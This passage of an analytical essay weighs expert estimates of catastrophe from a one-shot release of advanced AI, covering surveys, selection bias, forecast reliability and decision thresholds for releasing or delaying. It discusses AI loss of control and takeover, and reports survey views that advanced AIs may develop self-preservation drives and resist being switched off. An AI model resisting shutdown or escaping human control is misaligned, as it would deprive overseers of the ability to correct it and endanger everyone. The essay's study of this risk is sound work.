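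Williams's estimate is seven times Hubinger's, but only Williams's excludes futures in which governments or companies slow AI development. If he thought such a slowdown was 50% likely and would remove the danger, his overall estimate would be half as high, at 35%. A commenter on Hanania's article suspected that some low estimates already assume that governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI. Someone who gives a low estimate for that reason could still be very pessimistic about a one-shot release, because it could happen only if the restrictions had failed.

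"Catastrophe" can also mean much less than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts considered 24 risks and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion in 2005. In late spring 2026, FRI asked its panel about a disaster caused by AI that would kill at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Humanity could recover from such a disaster, and this definition excludes a peaceful but permanent loss of control.

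A forecaster who relies on past cases can justify very different numbers, even for the same question. Freitas Groff (2023) combined reference classes for advanced AI in several ways and got starting estimates for human extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. For AI gaining control over the resources people now control, the range was 5% to 60%. The choice of past cases and the choice between extinction and loss of control can therefore both change an estimate greatly before anyone has looked at a particular AI.

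### What do worried experts believe that others don't?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about the beliefs behind the estimates. ("P(doom)" means a person's probability of catastrophe from AI.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). He didn't ask them for probabilities. The table gives the average ratings for four of the statements.

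| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

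Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool that had no goals of its own and that its users could turn off, while people in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control. Surprisingly, the three groups gave similar answers about whether AIs will want to preserve themselves (last row). They disagreed much more about whether people could turn such an AI off.

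An academic who is calm about AI mainly because it can be switched off should be much more worried about a one-shot release. The averages don't show how many people reason this way. Only about 10 of the 111 participants were safety researchers, and most of those researchers came from one fellowship.

Field also found that the least worried participants knew the least about AI safety. Overall, 63% of participants had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. Field therefore thought safety researchers should begin by explaining their basic concepts. However, worried people have more reason to read about the subject, so their worry may have come before their knowledge.

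Other evidence suggests that ignorance explains only a small part of the gap. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, people who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. The skeptics in FRI's study spent many hours on the arguments without becoming much more worried.

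None of these studies measured what people think about the fragility of human values, or about how much developers can learn from weaker AIs. Yudkowsky and his critics argue mainly about those issues, so those issues probably matter a great deal among people who know the arguments. But nobody yet knows how much of the spread in the surveys comes from them.

### Who answers, and what they know

People who think AI is very dangerous are more likely to work on AI safety, attend talks about it and answer questions about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used a slightly reworded version of a general question from AI Impacts. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, which may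 explain part of the gap, but the rewording and the more than two years between the surveys may also have contributed.

Critics have suspected the same problem in AI Impacts' surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have been biased toward alarm. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Christiano estimated the possible size of the bias in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), AI Impacts' summary of the results. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the others, the true share would be about 20%.

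Suppose 180 of 1,000 researchers are worried. If 30% of the worried ones and 10% of the others respond, 54 of the 136 respondents, or 40%, will be worried. Christiano thought a threefold difference in response rates was implausibly large, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. Even a difference that large would leave about a fifth of researchers giving a probability of 10% or more, so selection can't account for all of the concern.

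Selection bias matters much more for interviews with insiders. In 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research recorded interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and released 12. According to SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found people through its own contacts, and mainly those with something to say agreed to take part. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders are very worried, but not of how many are.

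Researchers at AI Impacts think its 2024 survey underrepresents employees of the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey drew its sample. If those employees know something alarming, the results would only partly reflect it.

Some experts know things that outsiders can't check. In November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported that AI development there was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report because it could have helped competitors. A skeptic complained that too much was missing, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is very worried about AI, agreed that the debate needs far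 more concrete evidence.

But private knowledge can't explain why insiders disagree with each other. Hubinger and Williams both work at leading companies, and their estimates are far apart even after allowing for their different conditions. In 2012, a commenter asked Yudkowsky whether he was keeping the reasons for his optimism secret. He replied that he had already tried to share them, but that they would always sound more convincing to someone who could partly see how to solve the problem. An outsider can't easily tell this kind of expertise from overconfidence.

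Experts may also give estimates that differ from what they believe. In the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one respondent recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% to questions in an earlier survey where respected colleagues would probably say 10%. The respondent gave the honest number anyway, but others might not. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claimed that company leaders choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's viewers to be suspicious of her too, because an AI company pays her. This evidence is anecdotal so far, and nobody has measured whether such pressure raises or lowers the average estimate.

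### Three estimates from the same facts

Suppose Clara, David and Emma read the same documents about a planned one-shot release. They agree on how powerful the AI is, how careful its builders were and what checks the builders made. Each then estimates the chance that the AI's goals have a serious flaw, and the chance that such a flaw would be fatal.

| Forecaster | Chance of a serious flaw | Chance that the flaw is fatal | Chance of catastrophe |
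|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| David | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Emma | 95% | 95% | 90% |

Emma's estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 18 times Clara's. She thinks a flaw is only 1.9 times as likely as Clara does, but 9.5 times as likely to be fatal if it exists. If Emma persuaded Clara only that a flaw was 95% likely, Clara's overall estimate would rise from 5% to 9.5%. If she persuaded Clara only that a flaw would be 95% likely to be fatal, it would rise to 47.5%. They should therefore spend most of their time discussing what a flaw would do rather than how carefully the builders worked.

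Clara may also have answered a slightly different question. Suppose she reached her 10% by thinking that 40% of flawed AIs would try something lethal, and that people would fail to stop them one time in four. The second number doesn't apply to a one-shot release. Without it, her estimate becomes 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. This narrows the gap between her and Emma from 85 points to 70, though neither has learned anything new about AI.

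These numbers are only illustrative, but real disputes often follow a similar pattern. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed most about whether misaligned systems would defeat humans, and Field's participants disagreed more about whether AIs could be switched off than about what goals AIs will have.

Guessing someone's reasons from their total estimate is risky. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the probability of catastrophe into four factors and uses values that reproduce the figures of well-known experts, but describes those values as rough guesses. A total of 5% could come from a 50% chance of a flaw that is 10% likely to be fatal, or from a 10% chance of a flaw that is 50% likely to be fatal. Forecasters who reached 5% in these two ways would need quite different evidence to change their minds.

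### Did the question change, or the person?

Karnofsky's 2012 figure of above 90% was for one release under fixed conditions, while his later figure of 50% appears in a list of overall estimates. The lower number doesn't necessarily mean he changed his mind. Someone could hold both estimates at once, for example by believing that such a release has a 56% chance of happening and that nothing else could cause a catastrophe.

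In 2012, Karnofsky expected developers to build tools that only give advice, so he had little reason to expect the release he was describing. In 2016, he wrote that he had come to see the risks of advanced AI as much more important than he once did. His overall estimate may therefore have risen, even though the published number went down.

The question Yudkowsky was answering also changed. In 2012 he objected to a 90% estimate of catastrophe for a careful team with a theory of Friendly AI and a hundred able reviewers. International Business Times describes his present claim as one about AI that companies build with present methods, and notes that he refuses to give a polite percentage. He could, without contradicting himself, be hopeful about the first project and nearly certain that the second would kill everyone. In his 2022 list he still thought the problem was solvable in principle, writing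 that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months.

He also seems to have changed his mind about what careful people can achieve. In 2012 he asked how Karnofsky could know that a hundred reviewers would all miss a fatal flaw. By 2026 he used the Mars Observer to argue that experts with good theories can fail when they can't test under real conditions. This is close to Karnofsky's original reason for pessimism. MIRI, which once hoped to help build a safe AI, now campaigns for an international halt.

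Christiano has become more worried about the near future. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In November, according to Mother Jones, he saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. These statements suggest that he now expects the danger sooner, but they don't show whether his 46% has changed, because neither includes a number and the second covers disasters that humanity would survive.

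Hinton's estimate depends on how much weight he gives to other people's opinions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists it as 10–20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* lists it as about 50%. Hinton has said that his own view of the arguments would put the risk above 50%, but that he lowers it because people he respects are less worried. Both numbers are his, and in a survey he would give whichever one he thought the researchers wanted.

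In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of AI smarter than people. He has also said that he doesn't expect evidence to move this estimate below 10% or above 90% before humanity either survives or doesn't. Someone who expected tests on weaker AIs to be very informative would expect their own estimate to change more, though they couldn't know in advance in which direction.

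LeCun, one of the most consistent optimists, has long argued that engineers will make advanced AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, by improving the designs over many years. His argument is a reason to expect that nobody will face a one-shot release. It is a much weaker reason to expect such a release to go well, because the builders would have no chance to improve the design. His estimate of a less than 0.01% chance of catastrophe is for a future in which people keep getting more tries.

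## Can a probability for an event that happens only once guide a decision?

LeCun's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, below 0.01%, and Yampolskiy's, 99.9%, would usually lead to opposite decisions. Some critics think neither number should guide a decision, partly because a release that happens only once has no frequency for an estimate to match. A good outcome wouldn't refute an estimate of 90%, and extinction would leave nobody to check the forecast. Anyone alive afterward to compare the forecasts would find that the optimists did better, however great the danger was.

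### The case against using such numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that one-off events can have probabilities, but argue that forecasters have no good way to justify one for extinction by AI. No past event is similar enough to base an estimate on. Astronomers can use physics and observations of thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often large ones happen, but nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" because forecasters have only their own judgment to rely on.

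A good track record may not make up for the missing explanation, because skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI, and a record can hide large errors about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she reports any probability below 1% as 1%, even a one-in-a-million risk. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under another common rule. The logarithmic rule also gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that then happens, so forecasters who are unsure have a reason to err on the high side.

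Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using these estimates in public policy, and think they may help companies. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify doing so to the public, and that a guess is not enough. They want policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Their point about rare events matters most for choosing between estimates like 1% and one in a million, and much less for a one-shot release, where people disagree about numbers like 5% and 90%. If a forecaster regularly gives a 90% probability to events that happen 5% of the time, a handful of questions will usually reveal the error. The doubt about whether forecasting skill carries over to AI is more serious.

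The argument about justification also applies to whoever releases the AI. A company that activates it endangers everyone based on a controversial belief that it is safe, which reasonable people can also reject. A commenter on the essay raised a similar problem, questioning how the essay can confidently claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk.

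Another commenter asked what a probability of doom assumes people will do to prevent it. Forecasters can leave human action out of the estimate for an asteroid, but not for AI, because people build it and companies try to make it controllable as part of making a good product. This is a good criticism of estimates of the overall danger, but a one-shot release has a clearer baseline because its conditions already include what the builders have done, and the choice is between activating this AI and leaving it off.

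### What can discipline a one-off estimate?

Even when no frequency is available, a person's credences constrain one another. Suppose someone thinks an AI has a 30% chance of a serious flaw, and that only such a flaw could cause a catastrophe, but still gives catastrophe a 50% chance. They should then think it fair to pay 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe, and to sell for 30 cents a bet that pays $1 if there is a flaw. If they make both trades, they are down 20 cents and can't win it back, because any catastrophe that earns them $1 also means there was a flaw, which costs them $1. But consistency doesn't determine the number, since Clara's 5% and Emma's 90% were both consistent.

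People can also score forecasters on related questions. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can track who is consistently right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of AI milestones. For a one-shot release, useful questions might be whether a test will find a fault, or whether a repair will still work in the next model. A good record on these would be a reason to trust someone's estimate of how likely a flaw is, but a much weaker reason to trust their estimate of how likely a flaw is to be fatal, since nobody can safely check that.

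FRI's 2022 tournament rewarded forecasters for predicting one another's estimates, to avoid the long wait for answers. This works if thinking harder brings everyone closer to the truth. If there is little evidence, forecasters may score better by guessing that others will stay near the last published median.

A company that refuses to estimate the probability of catastrophe must still decide whether to release its AI, and its choice implies a judgment about whether the risk is acceptable. Stating a number makes it easier to see where people disagree. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15% estimate as techno-optimistic, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that it was about a thousand times too high for that label. They took this as evidence that people interpret the same number very differently, but they could notice the disagreement only because she had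 given a number.

### Ranges, and two kinds of 50%

Someone who finds a single number too precise can give a range, such as 5% to 90%, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. In the usual version, the person updates every probability in the range by Bayes' rule. If an AI passes the better test from the discussion of boxing, which catches 80% of dangerous AIs, the range becomes about 1% to 65%.

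If someone expresses total ignorance as a range of 0–100%, no test could ever narrow it, because Bayes' rule never moves a credence of 0% or 100%. So a useful range has to exclude some probabilities, and a critic can ask why it starts at 5% and not 4%. A range also needs a decision rule for cases where its two ends favor different options. A cautious rule is to choose the option with the best worst case, which usually means leaving the AI off. But then only the top of the range matters, and someone with a range of 5–90% will act just like someone with a range of 80–90%.

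A single probability also doesn't show how easily new evidence would change it. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and nobody has tossed a second coin, which may be heavily biased. Laplace's rule gives each a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, but the first estimate is resilient because it rests on 1,000 tosses, and the second mostly reflects our ignorance of the coin's bias. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the estimate for the first rises to only 50.5%, while the estimate for the second rises to 92%.

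Narayanan and Kapoor cite Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who count this responsiveness to new information as one of three dimensions of confidence. The other two are the quality of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of AI risk do poorly on both.

When people must decide immediately, the two kinds of 50% are equivalent, just as the two coins offer the same odds on one toss. The same is true when the size of the risk is uncertain. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, but warned that averages are misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose a release has a 90% chance of being a kind that carries a 1% risk, and a 10% chance of being a kind that carries an 80% risk. The average is 8.9%, although the risk is probably 1%. Someone who must decide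 now should use 8.9%, but someone who could first find out which kind of release it is should try to do so.

### When do 5% and 90% recommend the same choice?

Let p be the probability of catastrophe, B the benefit if the release goes well, and L the loss if it ends in catastrophe. Both B and L are measured against never releasing the AI. The expected value of releasing it is

(1 − p) × B − p × L

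This is positive only if p is below B/(B + L). The table compares what Clara and Emma should do.

| Loss compared with benefit | Release if p is below | Clara (5%) | Emma (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One twentieth as large | 95% | Release | Release |
| Equal | 50% | Release | Don't release |
| 9 times as large | 10% | Release | Don't release |
| 99 times as large | 1% | Don't release | Don't release |

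Two people who put the probability of catastrophe at 5% and 90% both refuse to release the AI if the loss from a catastrophe is more than 19 times the benefit of a safe release, and both release it if the loss is less than a ninth of the benefit. Between these points, their disagreement about the probability leads them to different decisions. Someone whose estimate is a range of 5–90% also gets a clear answer only outside these points.

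If the loss includes all the people who would otherwise have lived in the future, L may be so large that even a tiny p forbids a release. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God if there is any chance at all of an infinite reward. But never releasing the AI may also be dangerous, for example because of war or engineered diseases. Suppose it leaves a probability q of an equally bad catastrophe, and a successful release would remove that danger. The threshold is then

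(B + q × L) / (B + L)

If L is 1,000 times B, the threshold is 0.1% when q is zero and 5.1% when q is 5%. For very large losses, the decision depends mostly on whether releasing the AI is more dangerous than not releasing it.

### Where economists and philosophers put the threshold

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, estimates the acceptable risk from the value economists place on a year of life, which in the United States is about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a constant annual chance of killing everyone. Running the AI is worthwhile while the growth rate exceeds the annual risk multiplied by the ratio of the value of a year of life to annual consumption, which starts at 6. If the risk is 1% a year, the AI should be run, because 10% is more than 6%, but if the risk is 2%, it should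 be switched off at once, because 10% is less than 12%. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the result mainly shows how sensitive the decision is to the estimate.

As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them compared with staying alive, so they should eventually stop running the AI. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (logarithmic utility), they should run the AI with the 1% annual risk for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. With stronger risk aversion, they should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. Well-being has a ceiling in this case, so even infinite wealth can't justify a large risk.

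*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) also considers a single gamble, which is closer to a one-shot release. The acceptable risk is 33% with logarithmic utility and 2% or less with stronger risk aversion. But if AI would also halve death rates, even a very risk-averse person should accept a risk of about 25%, because the gamble then risks lives to save lives. Clara's 5% falls between these thresholds, so people who agree with her about the danger could still disagree about whether to release.

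Other calculations give very different answers. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that a planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid an extinction risk that looks almost negligible. A commenter on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* objected that Jones leaves out the true arguments against extinction and so overvalues options that risk it.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept a higher risk. Better safety methods could therefore increase the danger. Suppose a selfish developer will accept a 20% risk. If a new method lowers the risk of its AI from 30% to 10%, the developer will release an AI that it would otherwise have withheld.

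In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) gets a much higher threshold by considering only people alive now. He compares a release to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People have about 40 years left on average. If a successful release cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, they could expect about 1,400 years instead. So L is 40 years, B is 1,360, and a release lengthens the average life if p is below 97%. On this calculation, Clara and Emma should both release. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%, and Emma should refuse.

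A critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this stance all things considered, but wants to know what it implies because it may be part of a better view. His model also treats a 1,400-year life as 35 times as valuable as a 40-year one, although, as he says, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Another weakness of the comparison with surgery is that a release exposes everyone to a risk they can't refuse the way a patient can refuse an operation.

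### What is it worth to wait and test?

So far the choice has been between releasing now and never releasing, but builders can also wait. If they wait, they can still release next year, whereas they can't undo a catastrophe caused by releasing today. Jones cites Acemoglu and Lensman, who showed that it can be best to delay adopting a powerful technology when some of its harms are irreversible.

The table shows the value of a test to builders who start with a 50% probability that their AI is dangerous. The figures are for the test that 20% of dangerous AIs and 95% of safe ones pass, with the benefit set at 100 units and no harm from the test itself. The last column gives the gain over the better of releasing now and never releasing. The builders should run the test only if its expense and the loss from delay add up to no more than this gain.

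| Loss from catastrophe | Threshold for release | Value of releasing now | Value of releasing only after a pass | Worth of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 45 | 46.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 50% | 0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 300 | 25% | −100 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 1,900 | 5% | −900 | −142.5 | 0 |

In the last row, even an AI that passes the test has a 17% chance of being dangerous, which is too high for the builders to release it, so the test can't change their decision. A poor test, which 90% of dangerous AIs pass, would be worth only 2.5 in the second row and nothing in the others. If the 50% estimate were so resilient that no test result could change it, testing would be worth nothing in any row.

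Builders can also use a delay to make the AI safer. If they are going to release it, each percentage point they cut from p is worth a hundredth of B + L. With a loss of 300, cutting p from 20% to 10% is worth 40 units. Cutting it from 50% to 40% is worth nothing by itself, because 40% is still above the 25% threshold. It may still be a step toward an acceptable risk.

Bostrom calculates how long people should wait if safety work reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year. The next table gives some of his results for people who discount the future at 3% a year, are mildly averse to risk, and expect life after a successful release to be twice as good. The percentage in each cell is the risk remaining at release.

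| Risk now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait (5%) | No wait (5%) | 4.4 months (3.9%) |
| 50% | 4.4 years (48%) | 8.4 years (21%) | 3.6 years (4.2%) |
| 95% | 46 years (60%) | 14 years (22%) | 4.5 years (4.2%) |

The option to wait changes the advice for pessimists. Under Bostrom's 97% threshold, someone who estimates a 95% chance of catastrophe should release immediately if the only alternative is never releasing. If they can wait while safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, they should wait about 15 years, even without discounting or risk aversion. Someone who estimates a 5% chance should still release immediately.

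In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends developing the AI quickly and then pausing briefly before release, because he expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system under controlled conditions. Beckstead's strict case rules out such study, so any progress would have to come from theory or from weaker systems. If there were no progress, the best choice under the table's settings would be to release immediately at a risk of 50% and never to release at 80%.

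When Bostrom adds tests to the model, the best plan depends on the results. In one scenario, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk at release from 15.4% to 16.9%. The outcome is still better, because people release early when the tests go well and keep working when they don't. As Bostrom says, this requires decision-makers who will respond to a failed test.

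### The costs of delay

Bostrom's main argument against a long delay is that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligent AI might cure. In his model, each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any year before the release. If p, the probability of catastrophe, is 50%, a year's wait has to lower it to about 48.7% to avoid reducing a living person's chance of surviving until after a successful release. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future would instead weigh the drop in p against the yearly risk of some other permanent catastrophe. If that risk were 0.1%, lowering p to 49.95% would be enough.

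Waiting also harms some people more than others. The old and the sick may not live to see a later release, so Bostrom thinks they have more reason to want an early one. Jones finds that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people, because they gain more from extra consumption. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing toward superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

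Jones's figures suggest that reducing the risk can be worth a great deal, even without counting future generations. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the US produces per person in a year. But in about a third of his simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it.

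A pause can also fail to improve safety, and Bostrom lists several ways. Governments might exempt military projects or impose rules that add paperwork without reducing the danger. Computer hardware might keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. People might stop listening to warnings if an early pause seemed pointless, or a temporary pause might become permanent.

For a single company, the most direct danger of delay is that a less careful rival releases an AI first. Suppose a delay would lower the chance that the company's own release causes a catastrophe from 50% to 30%, and a rival's release would have a 60% chance of causing one. If there is a 40% chance that the rival goes first, the total chance of catastrophe is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 60%, or 42%, so the delay still helps. If the chance that the rival goes first is 70%, the total is 51%, slightly worse than releasing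 at once.
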